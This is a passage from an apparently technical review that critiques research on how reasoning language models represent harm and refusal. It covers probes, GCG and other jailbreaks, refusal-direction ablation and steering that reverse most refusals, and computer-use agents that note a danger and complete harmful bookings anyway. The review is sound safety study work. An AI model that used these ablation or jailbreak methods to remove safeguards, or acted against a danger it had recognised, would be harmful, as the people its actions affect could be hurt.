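Doubling every coordinate on a map can double the margin between the two groups if they are cleanly separated, but it doesn't change the separation d′. Maps of two different models have no common unit of length, so their margins are not directly comparable.

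A soft margin can widen when the groups overlap. If harmful and harmless prompts were thoroughly mixed, no boundary would separate them, the best w would be close to zero, and the margin would be very large. A wide margin is therefore little evidence of separation unless we also know how many prompts fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Different prompts for different models

The models also did not all receive the same harmful prompts, a problem that a better projection would not solve. GCG optimises its string against one model, so TARS and the answer-only model each received their own attack strings.

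TARS's wider margin could be a result of its robustness, in which case the margin can't explain that robustness. Suppose two models represent harm equally well but one is harder to attack. GCG finds strings that make a harmful request look acceptable to the weaker model, and the resulting vectors move towards the harmless group. The search often fails against the stronger model, so its vectors stay where they were and its margin is wider.

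The GCG prompts also end in a run of odd characters, while the XSTest prompts are short questions in ordinary English. Any model that detects the odd characters can separate the two groups without representing harm.

Where Kim and colleagues aimed the attack could also matter. For reasoning models, they optimised GCG to make the model write "Sure, here is how to" where its reasoning should start. After a harmless prompt, TARS normally starts with something like "Okay, the user is asking". A final-layer vector at the end of the input largely reflects the next word, so a successful attack could move it away from the harmless group just by changing "Okay" to "Sure". In the answer-only model, a successful attack and a harmless question both lead straight to a helpful answer, so their vectors may differ less.

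This could also explain why TARS had a wider margin than the supervised model, which also reasons. Under GCG, 31% of TARS's responses did not end their reasoning properly, compared with 8% of the supervised model's. The explanation is an inference from the design of the attack, and it depends on which prompt token the researchers read the vectors from. They do not name the token, and say only that the vectors are prompt embeddings from before the reasoning.

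### A fuller test of the same models

Researchers could fix these problems fairly simply by giving every model the same prompts, reading the residual stream at the request's last token in several layers, and fitting a new probe to each model using all dimensions. They could then compare the models' d′.

The probe would have to be tested on prompts it was not trained on. Each vector from Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 dimensions, but XSTest's 250 safe prompts and HarmBench's 400 harmful ones provide only 650 points. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Reducing the data to two dimensions also avoids this problem, but it distorts distances, and testing on held-out prompts does not.

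Researchers could keep the attacks in the comparison by pooling the GCG prompts made for all the models and running every prompt through every model. They could also add similar strings to harmless questions, so that odd characters no longer distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. If TARS still separated the two groups better than the answer-only model, the result would be much harder to attribute to the attack. The five mixtures would also provide five trained models per method, allowing a rough check of whether the difference is consistent.

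*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* comes closest to this design, because its probes used the full vectors and the same prompts for each version of the model. But the model's training was supervised, and the test was too easy to reveal an improvement, so the probes' near-perfect accuracy does not contradict Kim and colleagues.

### When only the answer earns a reward

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful about reinforcement learning. Because the reward usually depends only on the answer, they expect models to separate harmful from harmless requests well at the start of the answer but poorly at the start of the reasoning.

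They first measured how often a model's reasoning and answer disagree about safety. On the StrongREJECT prompts, the two disagreed in 23.6% of responses from the R1-distilled version of Llama-8B and in none from the deliberatively aligned GPT-OSS-20B. On harmful requests from the SafeChain dataset, GPT-OSS-20B's rate was 5.8%. Forcing the models to begin their reasoning with text that favoured compliance raised the rate in nearly every case.

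Then they compared pairs of prompts by the cosine similarity of their vectors. In the deeper layers of the R1 distilled models and GPT-OSS, a harmful and a harmless prompt were much less similar just before the answer than just before the reasoning. Principal component analysis of the vectors showed only weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts before the reasoning in all three models they examined.

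This does not show that the reward is responsible. Zhou and colleagues compared two moments in the same model rather than two models trained with different rewards, and the R1-distilled models were trained on R1's output with supervised learning. A model also writes a chain of thought before its answer, and that text differs between a bomb request and a bread request. That difference would probably move the vectors apart under any reward.

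The weak separation before the reasoning may be partly an effect of the measure. Suppose that every vector contains a common part of length 10, and that harmful and harmless prompts differ by +1 or −1 along a line at right angles to it. The cosine between a typical harmful and a typical harmless vector is then

(100 − 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.98

so the two look almost identical. If the spread along that line is 0.25, however, d′ is 2/0.25 = 8, and a probe would hardly ever confuse them. Principal component analysis can miss such a difference too, because it keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements show that GPT-OSS had a clear harm signal before it reasoned. A flat map can hide a distinction as well as exaggerate one.

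Zhou and colleagues propose SARA, which adds a reward for reasoning that recognises harm and acts on that recognition. In half of its training examples, the chain of thought begins with misleading text, so the model has to recover. A direct test of Zhou and colleagues' explanation would apply the same probe, before the reasoning starts, to a model trained with SARA and to one rewarded only for its answers.

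### Old answers in newly trained students

Distillation offers another way to look for a change in representation. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small student models on safety reasoning from seven reasoning models, the teachers. The students were already instruction-tuned, although the paper calls their original versions base models. Larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students, but the smallest teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, greatly reduced general ability. After training on its reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B lost about half of its score on tests of mathematics and knowledge.

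The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and found that many prompts that first drew an unsafe answer drew a safe one more than half of the time. To distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, they gave the student and the original model the same prompt and response, then computed the cosine similarity of the two models' vectors at the response's last token. Unsafe responses tended to have a higher similarity. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model and survives the new training. They made the students safer by generating eight responses and keeping the one with the lowest similarity at layer 12.

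| How they chose among eight responses | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, after supervised training | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% |
| Lowest similarity, after supervised training | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% |
| Lowest similarity, after reinforcement learning | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| Lowest similarity, ordinary instruct models | 0.8% | −0.5% | 2.3% |

The figures are average reductions in attack success relative to a single response, and a negative number means attacks succeeded more often. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts. In Qwen2.5-14B with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, for example, attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 16.9% to 8.6%. Choosing the best layer for each model and test set raised the average reductions to 42–56% after supervised training and 43–75% after reinforcement learning. These are upper bounds because the choice relied on the test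 results.

Reinforcement learning therefore did not remove the pattern. Llama Guard filtered the training examples, supplied the reward and judged the results, so a blind spot in that classifier would affect all three stages.

The average results also include failures. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the R1 distilled version of Llama-8B, choosing the least similar response raised attack success on StrongREJECT from 22.6% to 31.9%. The method made almost no difference against PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the model's responses. Of the two student models tested, attack success fell from 68% to 66% in one and stayed at 18% in the other. Choosing the least similar response also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions, by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge after supervised training.

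### Retained representations or retained habits

The experiment cannot show that these students still represent harm as the original model did. All eight responses come from the same prompt and the same weights, so the student's vectors at the request's last token are identical each time. The difference between safe and unsafe responses arises later, when the model samples different words.

A weak harm signal could still be part of the cause, by leaving the student close to the point where it might go either way. But the similarity score would not reveal that. Suppose that training adds a change Δ to the original vector h at right angles to it. The similarity is then

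1 / √(1 + (|Δ|/|h|)²)

The score is 0.995 when Δ is a tenth as long as h and 0.894 when Δ is half as long, whichever way Δ points. It measures how far training moved the vector, but not whether the movement was related to harm.

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that the students kept their old response habits. They learned from examples of discussing safety rules and then refusing or answering carefully, so training should affect their vectors most when a response resembles those examples. An unsafe answer is more like what the original model would have written, and the original and trained models process it similarly. The students also seem more confident in their old answers than in their new ones. When Pathmanathan and Huang chose the response with the highest self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence in its words, attack success rose by 46% to 87% after supervised training.

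Pathmanathan and Huang take the near-zero result for ordinary instruct models as a sign that the effect comes from adding reasoning. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It compares the instruct models with pretrained models that had no instruction training, and the developers of the instruct models trained them far more extensively than Pathmanathan and Huang trained their students. The students were trained with LoRA, a method that learns a small correction to the weights. A better control would be a student trained by the same method on the same requests, but with refusals and no reasoning.

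Refusal training without reasoning also moves a model's vectors. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measures how far the last token's vector shifts from its position in the original model on ordinary and jailbreak prompts. LoRA training on refusals shifted the vector less on ordinary prompts and more on jailbreaks than updating all the weights did. A large shift on dangerous prompts can therefore occur without safety reasoning, and even a shift that occurs mainly on those prompts may reflect a decision to refuse.

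The students could still provide evidence about representation if researchers measured the shift, Δ, at the last token of the request, before the response begins. For both harmful and harmless requests, they could split Δ into a part along the original model's harmfulness direction and a remainder. If training moved both groups equally along that direction, the gap between them would stay the same, however much the student had changed overall. If training moved harmful requests further up along it and harmless ones down, without increasing the spread within either group, d′ would rise.

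## Probes read along the chain of thought

A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens between a request and its reply, and each token has its own vector in the residual stream. Applying a probe at every token gives a curve of scores rather than a single one. When a model gives a harmful answer, the curve can help show whether it never represented the harm, stopped representing it while reasoning, or still represented it at the end and answered anyway. Most of the models studied this way learned to reason without safety-specific training, and many refused less often afterward, so their curves are mainly evidence about reasoning in general.

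### A fall at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would refuse. They gave the model each request together with its chain of thought and the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, then took the last layer's vector at the final token. The examples of refusal were harmful requests from AdvBench that the model had answered with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The examples of compliance were ordinary requests and answers from a collection of everyday conversations, UltraChat. The probe turns a vector x into a refusal score between 0 and 1:

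refusal score = σ(w · x + b)

where w and b are learned and σ is the logistic function. Trained on 256 examples, it classified more than 95% of held-out ones correctly.

Yin and colleagues then applied the probe at every token, from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, the score for harmful requests rose gradually and plateaued during the reasoning at about the same level as in safer models of the same family. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, which close the reasoning. They call this fall the *refusal cliff*, and it was larger in deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse harmful requests more reliably, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more frequent.

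Yin and colleagues conclude that the less safe models recognise harm and are set to refuse, but something suppresses the refusal just before they answer. If so, the failure would be in the link between recognising harm and refusing, or in the output step, and the models would still distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

Part of the fall is expected, because the probe was trained to predict the outcome from this position and should score low there whenever the model is about to comply. The high plateau is surprising, but the probe is least reliable there, because its training data contained no vectors from the middle of a chain of thought.

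Yin and colleagues point out that the closing tokens are the same for every request, yet the cliff appears only for harmful ones. This pattern could still arise if moving from reasoning tokens to closing tokens lowered w · x + b by the same amount for every request. If that amount were 4, a harmful request that went from 2 to −2 would drop from a score of 0.88 to 0.12. A harmless one that went from −4 to −8 would drop from 0.018 to 0.0003, which looks flat on a graph. Plotting w · x + b itself would reveal such a shift. The shift would have to occur only in the less safe models, since the others have no cliff, but this is possible because each model has its own probe.

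### Harm or refusal

The probe also cannot separate harm from refusal, because every refused request in its training data was harmful and every answered one was harmless. The plateau may mean the model is set to refuse, or only that its chain of thought is about a dangerous subject. If the probe mostly tracks harm, the cliff would mean the harm signal fades at the end, which is nearly the opposite of what Yin and colleagues conclude.

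*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) avoids this problem by using two probes. The first separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second separates harmful requests that the model refused from those it fulfilled. Reading both probes along the chain of thought would show which signal falls.

### Suppression heads and a small repair

To find the source of the cliff, Yin and colleagues used the probe to score each attention head's output separately at the closing tokens. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the refusal score. Switching off 3% of heads brought attack success below 10%, and switching off 10% more than doubled the refusal score.

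This is causal evidence that the models could still refuse many harmful requests without retraining. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the researchers chose the heads with the same ambiguous probe. The attack success measure also counts incoherent text as safe, and the researchers removed at most 3% of heads when testing generated answers because removing more can make a model's output collapse. A test on harmless requests would show whether the altered models had become more selective or just more likely to refuse.

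For a more practical repair, they measured how far the refusal score fell from its plateau on each of about 40,000 training examples from WildJailbreak. They then fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest falls. The table gives attack success rates for two R1 distilled models.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama-8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, Llama-8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen-7B |
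|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 with the largest falls | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a point or less with 700 examples and by 2 to 2.5 points with the full set. Training on only 700 examples would probably not be enough if the models first had to learn what harm is. But the comparison does not include 700 examples chosen at random, which might have worked as well, so it provides little evidence about whether using the cliff to choose examples finds the most useful ones.

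RealSafe-R1 would be a more direct test of safety reasoning. Its developers further trained R1 distilled models on reasoning about safety. Yin and colleagues list its 7B and 8B versions among their models, but in their written results they name only Phi and Qwen3-Thinking as having little or no cliff. Those two differ from the R1 distilled models in much more than safety training. Using separate probes for harm and refusal to compare RealSafe-R1 with the distilled models it came from would show whether safety reasoning raises the plateau, removes the cliff, or does both.

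### A fall at the first token

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the refusal signal falls at the start of the reasoning. They compared three R1 distilled models with instruction-tuned models from the same families. In each instruction-tuned model, they identified the attention heads that refusal depends on and used what those heads add to the residual stream as refusal vectors. They then measured how strongly the activations of both models in each pair pointed in the direction of those vectors at each token, averaged over layers.

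The distilled models' refusal signal partly followed that of their instruction-tuned counterparts while they processed a harmful request, then dropped at the first generated token. The gap between the two models in each pair, relative to the average strength of their signals, widened by 189% for Llama-8B, 100% for Qwen-14B and 20% for Qwen-7B. The size of the drop does not seem to predict how unsafe a model is, since Qwen-7B had the smallest increase in the gap but gave harmful answers to 49% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 37% for Llama-8B. However, the Qwen-7B pair is imperfectly matched because DeepSeek distilled that model from a version specialised in mathematics.

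Much of the drop may come from the first word of the distilled models' output, which is nearly always "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse. Yang and colleagues also link the drop to this opening. The first word may explain part of the contrast between refusal directions in Nguyen and colleagues' models too.

The first word still affects what the models write next. When Yang and colleagues made the models begin with a single safety-related token such as "Safety", attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in Qwen-7B and from 37.4% to 4.5% in Llama-8B.

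They then trained a new token to replace that word. They froze every weight in the model and learned only the token's vector, which is 4,096 numbers for Llama-8B. The token was placed between the request and the chain of thought. The 1,000 training examples followed the setup of STAR-1, the open dataset of safety reasoning. Because the token comes after the request, it could not change the request's vectors, so any gain in safety came from what the model did after reading the request.

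| Model and training | StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded | GCG attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, original | 37.3% | 62.0% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| Llama-8B, one new token | 2.2% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-8B, all weights on STAR-1 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen-7B, original | 49.2% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 13.2% |
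| Qwen-7B, one new token | 4.8% | 16.0% | 24.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-7B, all weights on STAR-1 | 0.2% | 10.8% | 15.1% | 41.6% |

On direct harmful requests, training one token worked nearly as well as training all the weights, so most of that improvement does not require a sharper representation of the request. Training all the weights worked better against disguised attacks, especially in Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks act earlier, by changing the model's internal assessment of whether a request is harmful, and that a token at the end of the prompt cannot repair that assessment. But full training also adjusts eight billion weights, compared with the token's 4,096 numbers. Its advantage could come from that extra capacity, so it does not establish that full training sharpened the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

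### How early the outcome is readable

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* uses probes at the first reasoning token to predict whether a model will eventually refuse. It tests Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and the deliberatively aligned GPT-OSS-20B. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.97 on harmful and harmless prompts together, and between 0.84 and 0.95 when the researchers scored the two kinds separately. The separate scores matter because a probe that detected only whether a prompt was harmful would do no better than chance within one kind. The first word itself predicted refusal little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60.

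The study also measured how far apart runs that ended in refusal were from runs that ended in compliance. This gap was wide at the start of the reasoning, narrow in the middle and wide again at the end, whereas Yin and colleagues' refusal score was high in the middle. The two results need not conflict, because the measure here is

J = (distance between the group means)² / total variance within the groups

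and the total includes variation that has nothing to do with refusal. Suppose the means are 4 apart and the spread along the line between them is 1. If the total variance is 100, J is 0.16. If the text then wanders over more topics and the total rises to 400 in other directions, J falls to 0.04, while d′ is 4 both times. A low J in the middle of the reasoning may therefore only reflect how varied the text is there.

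The study has no version of GPT-OSS from before safety training, so an early signal does not establish that this training caused the models to decide early. The study also applied several published safety methods to reasoning models, some at inference and some through training. The training methods made the models refuse more prompts, including harmless ones, without meaningfully increasing deliberation in the chain of thought.

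*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that harm can also be detected from the prompt when Qwen3-8B runs in thinking mode, with detection scores only 1.1 to 1.7 points lower than in ordinary mode. Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them cannot show the effect of reasoning training.

### Predicting unsafe answers from the reasoning

A model's chain of thought doesn't always lead to the answer it seems to be heading for, so reading the text may not be enough to predict harm. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compared text monitors with linear probes on five reasoning models. Three were s1.1 models, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of scientific and mathematical reasoning, and two were R1 distilled models. None had received safety reasoning training.

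The probe had to predict whether the answer would be safe. Because all the requests were harmful, detecting a harmful request was not enough. The researchers cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and recorded whether the answer was safe. The probe read the last layer's vector at the end of the sentence.

On StrongREJECT with the 7B s1.1 model, the probe had an F1 score of 69, compared with 52 for both GPT-4.1-nano and a classifier that looked for harmful content in the reasoning. F1 combines the share of a method's "safe" predictions that were correct with the share of safe answers it identified. On the R1 distilled models, the probe's lead was smaller (56 to 44 for Qwen and 58 to 52 for Llama). When measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, the best text classifier did slightly better than the probe on Qwen and clearly better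 on Llama.

In a smaller test on 60 examples, a probe trained on 100 examples also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

The probe may detect a decision that is not visible in the text. But it was also trained on labelled examples, which gave it an advantage over monitors that received none, because it could learn patterns specific to one model. Chan and colleagues partly addressed this by giving GPT-4.1 the same examples and by fine-tuning a text classifier, but neither matched the probe.

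In the 7B model, the probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The outcome seems to depend more on the reasoning here than in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, where the first token was already highly informative. In that study, the outcome may be determined earlier because of the models' safety training, but the two studies also differ in prompts, measures and model families.

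### The effect of pooling over tokens

A probe's reading at a single token can be misleading. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compared probes that read only the latest token with probes that *pool* (combine) information from all the tokens so far. They tested an R1-distilled Llama, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma-4 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The probes are small nonlinear networks that read many layers at once, so their success does not show that a harm signal lies along a single direction.

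The probes predicted whether the final answer to each request in the WildGuard test set would be harmful. The table shows the published AUROCs for three kinds of training data, averaged over the seven models.

| What the probe learned from | Latest token only | Average over tokens | Maximum over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled conversations placed in a fixed template | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| The same conversations in chat format | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
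| The model's own reasoning, labelled by its answers | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

An 80-billion-parameter language model that read the chain of thought averaged 0.82. Probe readings from the latest token changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. These readings were much better when the probe was trained on the model's own reasoning, so part of their weakness comes from a mismatch between training and test data.

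Pooling can also hide a late drop in the refusal signal, which is what Yin and colleagues looked for. Chrabąszcz and colleagues draw their curves with a running maximum, which keeps the highest value that each internal feature of the probe has reached so far. If a feature reaches 3 during the reasoning and drops to 0.2 in the closing tokens, its running maximum stays at 3. The final score can still fall, because the probe gives some features negative weights, but a signal that fades at the end barely shows in the curve. Pooled probes are therefore good for predicting a harmful answer but poor for locating where a refusal disappears.

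The high AUROCs also include some credit for recognising harmful requests, because the test set contains harmless ones too. Suppose that half of the requests are harmful and the model gives harmful answers to a fifth of those. A probe that perfectly separated the two kinds of request, but only guessed which harmful requests the model would fulfil, would have an AUROC of

(0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.9 ≈ 0.78

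The hardest cases combine safe-looking reasoning with a harmful answer. These made up 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the pooled probe found only about 40% of them, and a classifier that used the shape of the whole curve was not significantly better. Debatable labels may partly explain these results. In one example, a model reasoned that its ideas for prank calls had to be harmless, then suggested posing as a stranded hiker. An automatic classifier rated the reasoning safe and the answer harmful, though people could disagree with those ratings.

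### When someone alters the reasoning

Prediction alone cannot show whether the written reasoning affects the internal signal. Li, Damianou and colleagues tested this in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) by inserting a false step halfway through Qwen3-4B's reasoning and letting the model continue from there. Their method, *Concept Walk*, tracks the signal by averaging the token vectors in each reasoning step and taking the cosine similarity between that average and a safety direction computed from pairs of safe and unsafe requests.

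The requests were for music playlists. An unsafe one might be for a playlist celebrating fascist history, and the inserted step might be that musical taste is subjective, so the model can help. Li and colleagues called a case "hard" if altered reasoning changed the model's decision and "easy" if it did not. The safety signal shifted for many steps after the false step in hard cases, but in easy cases it moved only briefly before returning to its earlier course. Their main results come from harmless requests, because few harmful ones remained after filtering.

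The contrast follows partly from the experiment's design. The researchers chose the safety direction for its effect on refusal, following Arditi and colleagues' procedure, and sorted the cases by whether the decision changed. A signal that tracks refusal should shift for longer when the model changes its decision. The experiment does show that written reasoning can move this signal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a steering experiment in which the chain of thought affected refusal in its own right. Finding out whether altered reasoning changes how the model represents harm would require a direction tested separately from refusal, like the one Zhao and colleagues tested with their reply-inversion task.

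### Agents that note a danger and go ahead

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a behavioural study of computer-use agents, found a similar gap between recognising harm and acting on it. These agents are models that operate a computer by reading screens and clicking. The study used 600 office tasks in which the instruction and each screen are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session for Mei. One page shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C, and another shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40°C.

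Open-weight and other general-purpose agents completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI completed the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations completed fewer than two-thirds of the harmless task versions.

Zhou and colleagues showed two DeepSeek models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. With thinking switched on, the models chose to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and in only 9% to 15% of harmless ones. When they acted as agents on the same tasks, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful ones, and in 81% to 89% of those cases they had answered "stop" when asked separately.

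The reasoning often contained the same judgment. One DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs. In one case it described an MRI scan as dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, and then booked the scan. Thinking at high effort still lowered this model's rate of harmful actions from 70.9% to 17.5%.

An agent may answer a separate question correctly and still not make the same judgment while it works. Zhou and colleagues paused runs of the other DeepSeek model just before the final click and asked whether the action should go ahead. The model answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the warning fact was in the record on the booking site, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact earlier in an email. In some failures, therefore, the agent no longer takes the fact into account, while in others it states the danger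 and continues.

The problem also occurs outside safety. When the researchers replaced safety limits with spending limits or similar restrictions that appeared only on screen, the same model broke them in 100% of runs without thinking and 92.6% with thinking. On the matching safety tasks, the rates were 82.3% and 52.6%.

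## Steering models that reason before refusing

A probe can predict a refusal without showing what the refusal depends on. Before a reasoning model answers, it computes vectors for the request and writes a chain of thought, and the refusal could depend on either. Researchers test this by changing one and holding the other fixed. They have mostly used R1 distilled models, which had no documented safety-specific training, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which did.

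### Keeping, removing and rewriting the reasoning

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues steered the R1-distilled Llama-8B away from refusal on harmful requests that it refuses without steering. They kept the original chain of thought, removed it, or let the model write a new one under steering. Finally, they switched the steering off and gave the model only the new text.

| Steering | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
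|---|---|---|
| On | Original text, kept fixed | 39% |
| On | None | 70% |
| On | New text, written under steering | 94% |
| Off | The same new text | 48% of the effect in the row above |

When the original reasoning text is fixed, steering usually fails to reverse the refusal that the text led to. Without that text, reversals rise by 31 points. Refusal therefore depends on both the steered signal and the text, since steering has some effect with the text fixed and a larger effect without it. The last row reverses the setup of the first, so the text contains reasoning for complying and the model's vectors for the request are unaltered. The text alone has about half of the combined effect of text and steering.

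A simple sum reproduces the pattern. Let s be the signal from the request's vectors and t the signal from the written reasoning, and suppose that the model refuses when

s + t > 0

Normally s = 2 and t = 2. Steering lowers s to −1, removing the text sets t to 0, and using text written under steering sets t to −2. When the model is steered but keeps its normal text, the sum is 1 and it should mostly refuse. When it is steered and the text is removed, the sum is −1 and it should mostly comply. When it is steered and uses text written under steering, the sum is −3 and it should almost always comply. When it is not steered but uses text written under steering, the sum is 0 and it should be about equally likely to refuse or comply. The values are made up to match the results, but neither s nor t alone would give this order.

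In one published example, the model's reasoning goes through methods for breaking into an official's email account, with occasional remarks that this is illegal, and the model then refuses. The answer therefore doesn't simply continue the reasoning. In both published examples where steering reversed a refusal while the reasoning was held fixed, the reasoning was also mostly about how to carry out the request. Steering may reverse refusals mainly where the reasoning was already ambivalent.

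The "two signals" could be the same kind of representation at different tokens. Written reasoning affects the answer only through the vectors at its own tokens, and the published examples name a single place for steering, such as the end of the instruction or the end of the reasoning. The original text could therefore carry the same refusal direction past the point where Yang and colleagues changed it. Steering at every position while keeping the text fixed would test this. The 70% also depends on how often the model would comply without reasoning or steering. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made less safe models refuse more often, so removing the reasoning probably does not explain the rise in compliance by itself.

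Intervening on a single direction can seem enough to stop refusals when the intervention also applies while the model reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that ablating one refusal direction in Qwen3-14B raised harmful compliance from 11% to 91%, close to the 94% Yang and colleagues reached when the model rewrote its reasoning.

### Sampling the reasoning again

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the influence of the reasoning text without changing the vectors. They sampled five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers for each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full, specific compliance). They then compared how much scores varied across all answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers that followed the same chain.

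| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, chain of thought fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 0.65 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Comparing the squared standard deviations gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation the chain accounts for. It is about three quarters in the two R1 distilled models (1 − (0.108/0.212)² ≈ 0.74), about 60% in Qwen3-8B, and more than 99% in GPT-OSS-20B.

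This sounds like strong evidence that GPT-OSS decides by reasoning, but the total variation in that model is tiny. For most prompts, every chain leads to the same outcome, so the outcome is already settled when the model has read the request. Only on the few remaining prompts does it matter which chain the model happens to write. One such prompt asked for a social media post in favour of banning surrogacy. Two of the five chains led to a post almost every time, and the other three led to a refusal every time. (GPT-OSS-20B was also the judge, including of its own answers, though its scores resembled those of GPT-4o-mini on a sample of 200.)

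The harm signal at the request's last token is the same for all five chains, so the difference must arise later. But a finished chain often states the decision, as when GPT-OSS writes that it must refuse, so holding the whole chain fixed determines the answer almost trivially. To find where the outcome is decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains off at different sentences and let the model continue from each cut.

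In the R1-distilled Llama, the opening sentence could determine how the model responded. Researchers tried four openings for a request to create a hoax website that would cause panic, and sampled 15 continuations of each. The average score was 0.00 after openings that described what the user was asking for, and 0.60 and 0.77 after openings that took up the task in the first person. In the R1-distilled Qwen-7B, the same two kinds of opening scored 0.00 and 1.00. Both models had learned from R1's output and may have picked up the same habit from it. Such a habit concerns what the model writes, since all four openings follow the same harmful request and restate it in nearly the same words.

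GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusing or complying more gradually over its chain of thought than the distilled models did. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the distilled models imitate the form of deliberation without its full function, whereas GPT-OSS learned to reason through reinforcement learning. But GPT-OSS and the distilled models also differ in size, developer and safety training, and the comparison uses a handful of prompts chosen because their outcomes varied.

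*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tests more prompts and finds that the chain of thought has less influence. For each prompt, it compares 32 answers with thinking on to 32 with thinking off. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Where the outcome changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both, and it made the three other models comply more with both.

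The study also looked for places where the written reasoning shifted between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, and sampled 100 answers before and after each shift. Between 71% and 92% of the shifts had no significant effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always changed it in the direction of the shift. So the written reasoning can change whether a model refuses, as the steering results for the R1-distilled Llama also indicate, but in ordinary use it rarely does.

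### Directions from the prompt and from the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted two refusal directions from each model. The *prompt direction* is the average activation for prompts that the model consistently refuses minus the average for prompts that it consistently answers, measured at the template tokens after the request. The *reasoning direction* compares chains of thought that always led to refusal with those that always led to compliance, using all the tokens in each chain. All the prompts were harmful or borderline, so these directions should mix harm with refusal less than directions found by comparing harmful with harmless requests, as is usual. However, the refused prompts were probably still more harmful on average.

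They then removed each direction from every layer and token while the model reasoned and answered. The table shows the share of 487 held-out prompts that each model refused, where a refusal is an average score below 0.4.

| Model | No ablation | Prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
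| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

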